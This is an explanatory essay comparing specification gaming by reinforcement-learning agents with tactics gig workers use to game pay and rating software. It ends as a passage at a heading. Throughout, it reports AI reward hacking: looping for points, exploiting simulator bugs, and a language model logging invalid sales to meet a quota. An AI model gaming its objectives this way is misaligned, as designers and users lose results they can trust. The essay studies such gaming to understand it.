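# Strange exploits in reinforcement learning and ordinary gaming by workers: what one can tell us about the other

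## Proxies, exploits and what makes an exploit strange

An exploit is a way to raise a score without doing what the score's designers wanted. People sometimes find exploits at work, where software now measures and pays many workers. Computer programs sometimes find them in reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error. Workers' exploits tend to be easy to understand once somebody explains them, but some that programs have found are hard to understand even then. This difference affects what we should expect from more capable AI systems.

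*Lyft says drivers tampering with surge pricing could be booted* (Youn and Theodorou, 2019) describes a workplace example involving Uber and Lyft drivers at Reagan National Airport, outside Washington, D.C. The drivers knew when planes landed, and five minutes beforehand they all switched off their apps. The pricing software registered a shortage of cars and added $10, $12 or sometimes $19 to the fare. The drivers then switched their apps back on and collected the higher price. One of them explained the scheme to a television reporter in a few sentences.

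An AI example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. OpenAI trained a program to maximize the game's score, assuming that a high score would mean a well-run race. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the program instead steered its boat into an isolated lagoon and turned in a large circle, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way. Without finishing the race, the program still scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

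### Proxies and Goodhart's law

In both cases the designers relied on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they want. Ride-hailing companies want cars where passengers are waiting, and their software can count the drivers who are logged on. It treats a low count as a shortage and offers more money to attract drivers, as it did at the airport even though the drivers were already there.

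Designers often have no better option than a proxy. In the dungeon game NetHack, the real goal is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface, but learning programs achieve this so rarely that they would learn nothing from a reward for that alone. Researchers therefore train them on the game's running score. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that many high-scoring programs in a 2021 competition stayed in the early levels and killed monsters over and over.

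The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," which El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) take as their starting point in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*.

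*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, lists four ways that optimizing a proxy can fail to achieve the goal. Regressional Goodhart is the mild one. Height and basketball skill correlate imperfectly, so a coach who picks players by height alone gets some tall players who are not very good. In extremal Goodhart, which the paper regards as harder to anticipate, heavy optimization leads to situations unlike any in which the proxy and the goal used to go together. In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal correlate, but increasing the proxy does nothing for the goal. In adversarial Goodhart, other parties manipulate the proxy to serve their own aims. The airport drivers fit adversarial Goodhart well. The boat fits extremal Goodhart better, since ordinary racing never takes a player into an endless circle.

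El-Mhamdi and Hoang write the measure M as the true goal G plus a discrepancy ξ (M = G + ξ) and ask what happens to G as an optimizer pushes M higher. An optimizer here is any process that searches for behaviour with a higher score, whether a person, a workforce or a training algorithm. The answer depends on the tail of ξ, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. When they are common enough, the highest values of M come mainly from ξ, and pushing M further can be useless for the goal (the weak law) or harmful to it (the strong law). In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the earlier assumption that goal and discrepancy are independent. They find that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both have light tails, and they construct a case with a heavy-tailed discrepancy in which over-optimization occurs.

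In the lagoon, ξ is large. The lagoon is a small part of the map where the score does not track racing at all, and a player who only races will not find it. A proxy can therefore seem sound for years if the search is weak, then fail once the search is thorough.

### Specification gaming

AI researchers call the use of exploits specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that meets the literal terms of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and compares it to a student copying homework answers. In one example, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, so they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm earned the reward by flipping the red block upside down instead of stacking it.

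*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) gives a more recent definition with two conditions: the developers or users did not intend the action, and the action scores highly on an evaluation function. This definition applies to office work as easily as to games. In one of the paper's tests, a language model is short of its sales quota on the last day of the quarter and can reach it only by logging invalid sales, such as a colleague's, which a human salesperson could also think of doing.

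"Reward hacking" is a close synonym. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses it to emphasize exploitation of the reward signal or the evaluation mechanism. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that some writers use the term only for exploits during training, while others use it for exploiting any evaluation.

Both definitions depend on what somebody intended, which the behaviour alone does not show. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a mistake and later admired. Krakovna and colleagues place that move on the same spectrum as the flipped block and concede that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. People can also disagree about intentions. Lyft said that drivers who manipulate prices violate its guidelines. Drive United, a drivers' group, told ABC News that drivers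 were working together "within Uber and Lyft's terms" to cover their basic needs. Calling the log-off an exploit describes it from the designer's side, without judging who was in the right.

### Reinforcement learning and algorithmic management

In reinforcement learning (RL), the learning program is called the agent, and everything it acts on is called the environment. At each step the agent receives information about its situation, takes an action and gets back a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns situations into actions. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a household robot that gains reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it.

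An episode is one complete attempt at the task. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) defines it as a sequence of states, actions and rewards that runs from an initial state to a final one or to a limit on the number of steps. The agent is trained on the total reward over the episode, so it can learn to accept a small loss now for a larger gain later. Between episodes, training adjusts the policy so that behaviour followed by more reward becomes more likely. This process gives the agent no information about the task's purpose unless the designers have managed to put that purpose into the reward.

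Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, measure, pay and discipline workers. According to the University of Warwick's *Uber drivers are gaming the system and even going offline en masse*, Uber's system tracks drivers through their phones, ranks their behaviour automatically and bans them for low grades. The company also does not tell them how it calculates commissions and bonuses, so they have to infer the scoring rule partly from what happens to their pay. In this they are somewhat like a reinforcement learning agent, although they know what a taxi ride is for and can talk to each other.

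### Exploits of the scoring rule and of the environment

A score depends on a rule that says what earns points and on the system that applies the rule, such as a game engine, a physics simulator or a phone app. Either can be at fault, and Dharna and colleagues sort their cases by which one is. Two cases they collected from the strategy game StarCraft II show the difference.

In the first, researchers rewarded teams of agents for damaging enemy units, including the units' shields. Some enemy units regrow their shields, and the agents learned to let the shields recover and shoot them down again instead of destroying the units outright. Every move was ordinary play, and the fault was in what the rule rewarded. In other experiments, the researchers left out such intermediate rewards, and the agents learned to run out of the zone in which the training software controlled them. The game's built-in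 AI then took over their units and fought the battle competently. Here the rule was reasonable, but a gap in the environment let the agents collect the reward without learning to fight.

A designer usually fixes the first fault by changing the reward and the second by changing the software. But the boundary between them is fuzzy. The StarCraft researchers dealt with the runaway units by changing how the software handled its borders. If they had instead penalized agents for leaving, Dharna and colleagues would have classified the same behaviour under flawed rewards.

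Environment exploits can occur outside simulations. Krakovna and colleagues discuss a simulated robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground instead of walking. They attribute this to a false assumption about the simulator's physics, and point out that the designers of a real traffic system might also wrongly assume that its routing software has no bugs. Workplace software has bugs too, and a driver who closed the app at a certain instant to make it record the same trip twice would be exploiting the environment.

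The log-off and the lagoon are both exploits of the scoring rule. A person can often work out this sort of exploit by asking what the rule rewards. An exploit of the environment more often depends on a fact about the machinery that its builders do not know, so reasoning helps less and somebody or something has to find the exploit by chance.

### Four senses of "strange"

People call an exploit strange for several reasons, and a case that is strange in one sense may be quite ordinary in another.

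An exploit is unforeseen if the designers did not expect it. The boat's trick was unforeseen, since OpenAI had put CoastRunners into a benchmark for racing games. Yet anyone who watches the boat for a minute can see what it is doing and why this earns reward. Some of the agents in *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) learned to beat a fighting game's built-in opponent by tricking it into killing itself. The paper calls this strategy unintuitive, but it is also easy to explain.

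An unfound exploit is one that no human user of the system had discovered before. This is harder to establish, because it requires knowing what all the users have tried. OpenAI compared its boat's score with the average human score but did not report whether any player had ever circled the lagoon, so it is unclear whether the trick was new. Whether an exploit counts as unfound also depends on when the machine finds it. Dharna and colleagues describe M-FOS, a learning method whose agents discovered "extortion" in repeated games, a way of playing that secures one side an outsized share of the gains. Extortion is a legitimate strategy rather than an exploit, but it shows why timing matters. Human theorists had identified it at most a decade earlier, so if M-FOS had come a little sooner, extortion would have counted as a machine's discovery.

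An exploit is unexplained if people cannot account for it even after seeing it. The best-known case comes from *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018), which used an evolution strategy to play Atari games. This method is not RL in the narrow sense, though it also learns by trial and error. It makes hundreds of randomly altered copies of a game-playing network, scores each copy on one episode and blends the best of them into the next version. In Qbert, a game about hopping between platforms, it found two exploits. In the one that is easy to understand, the player's character jumps off the edge when an enemy is right beside it, and the enemy follows. The character loses a life, but the points for the kill earn a new one, and the cycle repeats.

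In the other, the character finishes the first level and then hops around seemingly at random. The game does not move on to the second level, the platforms start to blink, and the score climbs to nearly a million. Chrabaszcz and colleagues say only that this happens "for a reason unknown to us." The trick was also fragile, as the same network scored low in 22 of 30 test runs with slightly different starting conditions.

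The "us" in "unknown to us" is three machine-learning researchers, and someone who knew the game's code might be able to explain the exploit. Similar puzzles have been solved. In an experiment that Dharna and colleagues retell, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search in 2002 to design an electronic oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave. The winning circuit scored almost perfectly, although an oscilloscope showed that it did not oscillate stably. Closer analysis found that it was a radio receiver that picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. Anyone who calls an exploit unexplained should therefore report who tried to explain it and how hard they tried.

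Finally, an exploit may be easy to understand but need timing or precision that a person cannot manage unaided. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018) points out that people respond to what they see far more slowly than the 60 observations per second that its game supplies. An agent that makes a decision on every frame can react faster than any human, as *For How Long Should We Be Punching?* (2026) notes of fighting games. *At Human Speed* (2018) added a delay between an agent's choice of action and its effect in Super Smash Bros., and performance fell drastically. With an added component that predicts what will happen during the delay, the agents could again challenge world-class players. Researchers could also use such a delay to test exploits. If an exploit stops working under a human-like delay, and retraining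 does not bring it back, it probably depended on speed.

By 2019 the drivers' log-off was not strange in any of these senses. Uber said it had technical safeguards against the tactic, so the company had foreseen it. Drivers had found it and could explain it, and anyone with the app could take part if enough others did the same.

### What a record of workers can leave out

The evidence on how workers game software comes from interviews, forum posts and news reports. These sources can include only exploits that some worker found and was able to carry out. They may also include few exploits that nobody understands, since those are harder to pass on. The absence of strange exploits from these sources is therefore weak evidence that measured workplaces do not contain them.

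Such a record may understate the number of exploits, their variety, or both. If it understates only the number, a stronger optimizer would find more tricks like the log-off, and an employer who had studied the old ones would have a fair idea of where to look. If it also understates the variety, the missing exploits would include bugs in the machinery, behaviour that nobody can explain and feats of timing, and even a long list of workers' tricks would be poor preparation. Krakovna and colleagues give a reason to take the second possibility seriously. They argue that even when a specification is only slightly wrong, a very good algorithm might find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm would miss it and end up closer to what the designer wanted.

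The evidence from AI is also biased, but in the opposite direction, towards surprising exploits. Dharna and colleagues chose their 26 anecdotes because they were surprising. *Specification gaming examples in AI* introduces a catalogue for behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". Dull exploits are less likely to get into such collections. Workers, meanwhile, have reasons to keep quiet. The airport drivers would not give their names, and Lyft threatened to remove anyone who manipulated prices. Comparing the oddest exploits found by algorithms with the tricks that drivers will admit to on television would therefore exaggerate the contrast. A fairer comparison starts with how algorithms and workers search for exploits.

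## How workers find and spread ways to game a metric

A worker who games a metric has usually first noticed a pattern, such as a type of job that keeps coming back at a higher price. The worker guesses at the rule behind it, then tests the guess by working differently and seeing how the week's pay changes. If the result looks good, other workers hear about it. The company may then change its software, and workers have to start guessing again.

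Bloomberg's *DoorDash drivers game algorithm to increase pay* (2021) describes how two drivers in Pennsylvania's Lehigh Valley found and spread a tactic for raising pay at DoorDash, an American food-delivery company. Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos met in 2015 in an airport lot while waiting for Uber passengers. As Uber cut its rates, they tried other apps, tested ways to earn more from each, and met other gig workers at a casino to compare notes. They noticed that when one driver declined a DoorDash delivery, the app offered it to another for slightly more. They reasoned that pay would have to rise if enough drivers refused low-paying jobs. In October 2019 they started a Facebook group called #DeclineNow, which urged members to reject any delivery that paid less than $7, at a time when DoorDash's minimum was $3.

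### Testing a guess and getting round the reply

According to Vice's *Organized DoorDash Drivers' #DeclineNow Strategy Is Driving Up Their Pay*, drivers on a Facebook page compared accepting every order with declining selectively, over just over nine hours of work. Those who accepted everything earned $12.41 an hour before expenses, while the selective drivers earned $21.15. The gap was proportionally wider per mile, at 68 cents against $1.26.

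Vice does not give the number of drivers, and nine hours is little time to distinguish a real gain from a lucky evening. The comparison also doesn't test #DeclineNow's stronger claim that mass refusal raises DoorDash's rates, because a driver who turns down a $3 job and gets a $9 job next will earn more even if rates never change. Bloomberg found no reliable way to measure the effect on rates, though members said their pay had gone up.

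Drivers who refuse work can also lose benefits. DoorDash gives "Top Dasher" status to drivers who accept at least 70 percent of offers and meet some other targets, which lets them work at times when the app limits the number of drivers. Levy, who declines about 99 percent of his offers, doesn't get this status. On ride-hailing platforms, drivers can lose the job if a tactic they try fails. According to *FareShare* (2025), these platforms may restrict a driver's account over acceptance rates, ratings or alleged violations, often suddenly and with little chance of appeal. The paper presents a tool that helps labour organizers calculate the lost wages of drivers whom a platform has wrongly cut off. Drivers who face this risk have good reason to try only tactics that already seem likely to work.

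In November 2019 DoorDash told drivers that the offer screen would show only a minimum payment, which could leave out part of the customer's tip. This made it harder to pick the good orders, which drivers thought was the purpose, and some found a way round it. An old Android version of the app had a home-screen widget that led to the full amount. To use it, a driver had to install the old version, disable Google Play, sign in, enable Google Play again and then open the widget. Vice describes these steps but doesn't explain why they work. Presumably Google Play would otherwise have interfered with the outdated app, and the widget was made before DoorDash decided to hide the tips.

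### Mass log-offs at Uber

The log-off became widely known in August 2017, when the University of Warwick announced a joint study with New York University. The researchers, Mareike Möhlmann, Ola Henfridsson and Lior Zalmanson, interviewed Uber drivers in New York and London and analysed 1,012 posts from UberPeople.net, an independent forum for drivers. *Hands on the Wheel* (Möhlmann and Zalmanson, 2017), the project's conference paper, sorts the drivers' responses to Uber's software into guessing, resisting, switching and gaming.

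A London driver on the forum told the others to stay logged off until prices surged. When somebody asked why, the answer, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Uber conspiracy*, was "Less supply high demand = surge." The driver needed only this everyday idea of how prices work to explain the exploit completely. Another driver warned that Uber would find out, and the first replied that Uber already knew because it happened every week.

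The researchers also found drivers avoiding UberPool, in which one car picks up several passengers heading the same way. Some accepted the first passenger and then logged off or ignored further requests to avoid detours. One driver reported that after two or three days of this, the app stopped sending UberPool requests. Uber may have meant this as a punishment, but the driver was delighted.

Uber told The Telegraph that log-offs were "neither widespread or permissible" and pointed to safeguards that it cited again after the airport report in 2019. Naked Security's *Uber drivers game the system* reproduces the statement. In Youn's *Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport* (2019), Zalmanson says that his team found "some incidents" of attempted coordination in 2016 and 2017, and that only Uber could identify artificial surges with near certainty.

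Some working drivers did not believe it at all. Wright (2017), in *Your Private Driver*, a column by a Los Angeles driver, dismissed the study and said he had yet to see any sign that a mass log-off had ever happened. At most he had seen a few dozen drivers commit to one, in a city with thousands on the road. Other drivers would take the waiting customers, he argued, or the passengers would wait for the price to drop, and when the absent drivers all came back at once the surge would vanish. He also disputed Henfridsson's statement that UberPool dodgers kept a 30 percent commission instead of the usual 10, since drivers kept 75 percent of the fare. (Dodging would still save them the detour, whatever the commission.)

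The airport had unusual advantages, though. WJLA's *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges*, the original television report, describes 120 to 150 drivers waiting in a single lot and turning off their apps for a minute or two, several times a night. Avedian (2019), in *Can Uber drivers really manipulate surge pricing as reported in the media*, suspects the drivers on television just wanted attention, but concedes that the trick might work at an airport with a very small queue. He adds that the station found no evidence of the trick at the area's two other major airports, apparently in part because they lacked a central waiting lot.

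### When logging off pays

Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, checked the airport story against price records. An Uber fare combines a base cost, set by the trip's length and duration, with a surge fee that depends on supply and demand. Late in the evening at Reagan National, the base cost stayed level while the surge fee repeatedly rose and fell sharply, with no apparent correlation with the passenger capacity of arriving planes. This pattern is much easier to explain by drivers creating shortages than by changes in demand.

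The same paper works out when drivers have a reason to do this. In its simplest model, two drivers compete for an average of D customers, where D is between one and two. If both stay online, each has a D/2 chance of a customer at the base fare. If both go offline and return before the price adjusts, each has the same chance of a customer at the highest fare. If only one goes offline, the other is certain to get a customer at an intermediate fare, and the offline driver gets one only if a second customer appears, which happens with probability D − 1.

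Whether two drivers log off together to trigger a surge depends on the maximum surge fee and on D. Suppose the base fare is $10, the maximum surge fee is $5 and D is 1.2. On average, each driver earns $6 if both stay online and $9 if both log off. But a driver who stays online while the other is off earns $10.83, so both are tempted to cheat and both end up online, as in the prisoner's dilemma. If the maximum surge fee is $10 instead, each earns $12 when both log off, and cheating brings only $11.67. Neither driver then gains by staying online if the other logs off, but neither gains by logging off alone, so the outcome depends on trust. If D rises to 1.8 with the same fees, each driver earns more by logging off, whatever the other does.

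Wright's objections fit this model well. If passengers give up as fares rise, logging off pays under fewer conditions. The model also assumes that returning drivers can accept a customer before the software lowers the price, which is easier for a group sitting beside a terminal than for drivers scattered across Los Angeles. Wright was probably right that the tactic would not work in his own city, but wrong to conclude that it could not work anywhere.

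Schröder and colleagues then looked for similar price patterns on 137 routes in 59 urban areas and found them in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, New York and Chennai, among other places. They do not claim that drivers caused all of these surges. Uber had responded to the airport reports by limiting the surge fee, but the fee at Reagan National kept jumping, now to the same amount each time. A limit may do little to stop the gaming, because in the model, when passengers are sensitive to price, drivers have a stronger incentive to log off if the maximum surge fee is small.

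### Forums, base camps and rules for members

A log-off needs many drivers, but the apps give them no way to talk to each other. Lindsey Cameron, a Wharton management professor who has driven for Uber, calls online forums "the virtual water cooler" in McCarty Carino's *What if gig workers could train the algorithms that determine their pay* (2021). Only a minority of drivers are active on them. These drivers share their best guesses about how the software sets prices, so someone who sees no clear pattern in their own shifts can learn of one from other people's. The Asbury Park Press (2024) reports a 2023 exchange in which a new DoorDash driver posted a week's pay of $162.14 for 23 deliveries and asked whether it was good. Someone calculated that it came to $15 an hour before petrol, and another driver advised declining orders that did not pay enough.

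Forums can also lead workers to act on a guess. *How Uber drivers game the app and force surge pricing* (Solman, 2017) quotes researchers who observed that Uber drivers echoed each other's stories, "creating an urge to act." Repeating a story doesn't test it, so a false theory could spread in the same way.

#DeclineNow went further and disciplined its members. Moderators suspended people who questioned the $7 minimum, and one former moderator told Bloomberg that she had suspended hundreds. Critics called the group toxic and pointed out that a single minimum ignores differences between regions. Veena Dubal, a law professor who studies gig work, thought the shaming might be part of whatever success the group had, because it is hard to get people to stick to collective action without consequences. She also noted that bonuses keep attracting new drivers who know nothing of the plan. *Sync or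 Sink*, a 2025 paper on collective action against algorithms, tries to work out mathematically how such efforts fare when participants coordinate imperfectly, a problem that it says nobody had studied for online collective action.

In Jakarta, drivers also meet in person. For *Algorithmized Not Atomized* (2023), Qadri visited 30 communities of motorbike-taxi drivers who work for the apps Gojek and Grab. These communities run hundreds of WhatsApp groups and thousands of "basecamps", roadside shelters that the drivers build themselves. Qadri watched a senior driver at one basecamp advise others on how to recover a lost account, and a driver at another explain how to recognize fake orders. The camps exist mainly for mutual aid, including insurance funds and help after accidents, but drivers can also share any useful trick there.

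### False locations and trained accounts

Some tricks that circulate among drivers in Jakarta are more technical than logging off. Gojek's software favours drivers close to the pick-up point. Vice's *Delivery Drivers Are Using Grey Market Apps* describes a dozen drivers edging towards the centre of a McDonald's car park in the hope of an order, while others sit under nearby shelters and use an app that sends Gojek a false GPS position in the middle of the car park. Some of these spoofing apps have more than 500,000 downloads.

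Unofficial apps for Gojek drivers grew out of informal technical support. Drivers who were good with phones began fixing other drivers' problems for a small fee, then started writing apps that enlarge the text, accept orders automatically or filter out long trips. Buyers get manuals on how to take control of the phone's operating system and hide the app from Gojek, so a driver can use an exploit without understanding how it works, as long as the person who wrote the app does.

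Workers can also use spoofing to record work they never did. Some Jakarta drivers faked a GPS trail for an entire order without moving, and the authorities arrested rings that had made millions of rupiah this way (a million rupiah was about $70). *Data Justice Stories* (2022) reports that drivers in India and Nigeria combined spoofing apps with extra phones and SIM cards to order rides for their friends, after ride-hailing companies cut bonuses and made the daily targets hard to reach. An office worker can similarly use a mouse jiggler, a device that keeps the pointer moving so that monitoring software registers activity.

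*The bizarre reason Amazon drivers are hanging phones in trees* (Roberts, 2020) relays a Bloomberg investigation into Amazon delivery drivers in Chicago who hung phones from trees near Whole Foods stores and Amazon depots. Amazon's Flex app awards delivery routes partly by distance, so drivers could gain an advantage by placing a real phone nearby, at any height, without faking its coordinates. The phones in the trees shared accounts with phones that drivers carried elsewhere. Drivers suspected that a middleman was running the scheme, and one source estimated that this person took $8 of the $18 hourly pay.

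The Counter's *Why are Whole Foods and Amazon delivery drivers hanging cell phones off trees?* reports that drivers combined the hanging phones with other software hacks, which let them grab jobs seconds before others in the network heard of them. Amazon changed its app, which took only a "few lines of code," according to a source cited in AppleInsider's *Amazon stops Flex drivers gaming system by hanging iPhones from trees*. The phones disappeared, and drivers who were miles from the stores told Bloomberg that they were getting routes again, Engadget reported.

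Gojek has had less success with a quick fix. It suspends the drivers it catches and keeps improving its detection, but the app writers keep finding better ways to disguise their apps. Gojek has also copied some of the apps' features. It now officially offers automatic acceptance of orders, and for a while it let drivers filter orders, but it withdrew that option when too many of them used it.

Pulitzer Center's *The Gig Workers Fighting Back Against the Algorithms* (2022) describes a stranger practice called "account therapy". A Jakarta driver called Kejo was getting mostly food deliveries and wanted passengers. He had noticed that the Gojek app learns from the jobs a driver accepts, so he rejected every food order and took only rides. After a week without work, the app began sending him passengers. Other drivers hand their phones to a paid "therapist", who spends a week working to restore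 the account.

Kejo's theory is plausible, and testing it cost him a week's income, but one account's recovery after a week is not enough evidence that the therapy caused it. Drivers also have a word, *gacor*, for an account that gets a steady stream of orders for no reason anybody can find. Mustika and Savirani (2021), in *'Ghost Accounts', 'Joki Accounts' and 'Account Therapy'*, studied such practices in another Indonesian city, Yogyakarta. They found that drivers used them individually but learned them from each other on social media, and that even widespread use had not significantly changed drivers' relations with the companies.

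### Tactics that work through other people

Other exploits depend on a customer. In *Expanding the Locus of Resistance*, Cameron and Rahman studied two large platforms under invented names: RideHail, which assigns passengers to drivers, and FindWork, where clients hire freelancers for jobs such as programming. They spent years on the platforms as workers and customers, did more than 180 interviews and read the messages from 200 FindWork projects. On both platforms, customers rate workers from one to five, and the software uses the average to decide who gets more work.

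Workers have the most freedom before a job starts, since the customer cannot rate them yet. RideHail drivers called passengers, supposedly to confirm a name or an address, and cancelled if the person sounded likely to leave a bad rating. Some drivers in airport queues who disliked a destination told the passenger a sob story and asked them to cancel. The software attributed the cancellation to the passenger, so the driver kept first place in the queue. On FindWork, one freelancer offered a low price in return for a promise of five stars.

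Once a job is under way, the worker has to keep the customer happy. One freelancer who was building a computer game waited until the client was pleased, then suggested closing the contract and opening another for the rest of the work, and the client agreed at once. FindWork counted each contract as a separate project, so one happy client could give several perfect ratings. Another freelancer failed to finish a phone app and had an angry client, but he still held the source code. He refunded eight hours of pay and got a five-star rating by promising to hand over the code afterward. RideHail drivers who expected a bad rating sometimes cancelled the trip just before the destination so that the passenger could no longer rate them, although they lost part of the fare and their insurance cover for the last stretch.

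After a job, workers have few ways left to influence their rating. Some drivers gave one star to any passenger who seemed likely to give them one. They thought RideHail would compare the two ratings, and that a driver who had given five stars out of politeness would look guilty. They had no direct knowledge of how the company treated such cases, so the tactic may have only lowered the passenger's score.

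Amazon warehouse workers deal with scanners and managers rather than customers. For *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, Cheon and Erickson (2025) interviewed 16 of them as part of two years of ethnographic research. They found that the work the system tracks often differs from the work people do, so someone has to reconcile the two. The workers call their methods for handling the system "tricks". Cheon and Erickson connect these tricks with the sociologist Michael Burawoy's account of a factory where machine operators made a game of beating their quotas. The operators enjoyed winning, and the company got more output. A manager who benefits from such a game has little reason to stop it, and workers who understand this know roughly how far they can go.

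Workers can also use an official's incentives more openly. Before Jakarta hosted the 2018 Asian Games, a drivers' association threatened a strike that would have disrupted transport to the events. The transport ministry, facing international embarrassment, agreed to meet the drivers and later gave motorbike taxis legal recognition. The drivers were bargaining rather than using an exploit, but they relied on the same understanding of what other people want to avoid.

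### How strange the workers' exploits are

Workers found all of these tactics, so none is strange in the sense of "unfound", and the table sorts them by the other three senses. We often have to infer whether a company foresaw a tactic, since companies seldom discuss their expectations. *Algorithmic Management of Work on Online Labor Platforms* (Möhlmann, Zalmanson and colleagues, 2021) added interviews with Uber executives and engineers to the drivers' accounts. But most of the evidence comes from workers, including in recent research such as *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), which interviewed drivers, couriers and home-service workers around New Delhi and Bengaluru.

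| Tactic | What it exploits | Unforeseen? | Unexplained? | Beyond human execution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging off together | Pricing rule | Not by 2017 | No | No |
| Declining cheap deliveries | Pricing rule | Probably not | No | No |
| Ignoring UberPool requests | Job-assignment rule | Probably not | No | No |
| Ordering rides for friends | Bonus rule | Unclear | No | No |
| Spoofing GPS | Location sensor | Not once Gojek began detection | No | No |
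| Hanging phones in trees | Location sensor | Probably | No | Only the software that grabs jobs |
| Using a mouse jiggler | Activity sensor | Probably not | No | No |
| Reading hidden tips in an old app | Software | Probably | Partly | No |
| Account therapy | Job-assignment software | Unclear | Partly | No |
| Asking passengers to cancel | Cancellation rule | No, policy forbids it | No | No |
| Splitting contracts or trading work for stars | Customer rating | Unclear | No | No |
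| Rating the passenger badly first | Customer rating | Unclear | Its effect is unproven | No |

Workers' tactics are not always ordinary. The hidden-tip trick exploits leftover software and requires a sequence of steps that few people would hit on by chance. Software that claims jobs within seconds does what a person with a phone cannot do reliably. Cameron and Rahman also mention delivery drivers who used bots (automated programs) to get the more lucrative assignments. A worker who writes or buys a bot gains a machine's speed, although a person still chose what the bot should do.

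Even so, when drivers have a method that works, someone can usually give a short reason for it, unlike the blinking platforms in Qbert. The *gacor* accounts come closest to the Qbert case, since drivers can see the benefit but can't say where it comes from. But drivers haven't learned to produce such an account at will. Getting one is still a matter of luck, and some drivers pay a therapist to imitate it.

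The more inventive tactics tend to rely on knowledge of people. The freelancer with the unfinished app had to judge that his client wanted the code more than she wanted to leave an honest rating. Drivers who ask a passenger to cancel rely on the passenger not knowing the rules. A program trying random actions on FindWork would be unlikely to discover that it could trade code for a better rating, because the rating changed only after several messages that made sense to one particular client.

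## How trial and error finds simulator bugs

Trying random actions works much better in a simulator than in a negotiation with a client, because a simulated agent can make millions of attempts and gets a score for each one. The agent does not need to suspect that a bug exists. If it triggers one by chance and its score goes up, training makes the actions that led to the bug more common. Small variations on those actions then produce better versions of the exploit, until it works nearly every time.

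### The policy-gradient update

A policy gives each available action a probability, and the agent picks among them by chance. The probabilities depend on the policy's parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, which researchers write as θ. Policy-gradient methods adjust these numbers after seeing what reward an action brought. The simplest is REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) gives its update as an average over many samples, and for a single sample it comes to this:

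Δθ = α × (r − b) × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here s is the agent's situation, a is the action it took, and r is the reward that followed or, in a long task, the total reward from that moment to the end of the episode. The baseline b is a reference level, such as the average reward so far, and α sets the size of the step. The last term, the gradient of the log-probability, is the direction to move the parameters to make action a more likely. The parameters move in that direction if the reward exceeds the baseline, and in the opposite direction if it falls short, which makes the action less likely.

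As long as the baseline does not depend on the action, it leaves the average update unchanged and only makes individual updates less noisy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore warns against mistaking it for a penalty.

A made-up example shows how fast this can work. Suppose an agent pushes a ramp against a wall in the ordinary way 99 percent of the time and earns 1 point. The other 1 percent of the time, it pushes at an odd angle, the ramp slips through the wall, and it earns 11 points. Until the agent first tries the odd push, every episode earns the average, so r − b is zero and the policy doesn't change. The odd push first comes up after about 100 episodes on average, and then r − b is 10. With a standard two-action policy and α at 0.1, that single update raises the probability of the odd push from 1 percent to about 7 percent. If the baseline has hardly moved, the next success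 raises it to about 32 percent and a third to about 65 percent. The baseline then rises too, so the ordinary push now earns less than average.

Real episodes contain hundreds of actions, and the agent isn't told which of them led to the reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that REINFORCE therefore makes every action in a high-reward run more likely. Useless movements usually lose this advantage over many episodes, because they turn up in bad runs too. But a useless movement that doesn't lower the reward may survive for a long time, so a learned exploit can contain steps that don't help it succeed. This makes it harder for someone watching to tell which steps matter.

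The formula also has no term for whether an action was fair, what the designers meant, or whether the physics made sense. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains that researchers can estimate the gradient by running the policy and recording the rewards, without describing how the environment works. This is convenient when the environment is a game engine that nobody could write down as an equation, but it also means that the agent learns from a bug in the engine in the same way that it learns from gravity. The agent has no concept of a bug, whereas a driver who fakes a GPS position knows that the car is somewhere else.

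The agent also cannot learn an exploit that it never samples. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point about accidents. Without prior knowledge, an agent of this kind will not avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action or a similar one. Similar actions help because updating a neural network on one situation also changes its behavior in situations like it. Even so, a trick that needs ten unusual actions in a row, each with a probability of 1 percent, would come up on average once in 10²⁰ attempts. An agent can realistically find such a trick only if some of the steps bring reward on their own, or if it has already learned part of the sequence for another reason.

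### Hide-and-seek

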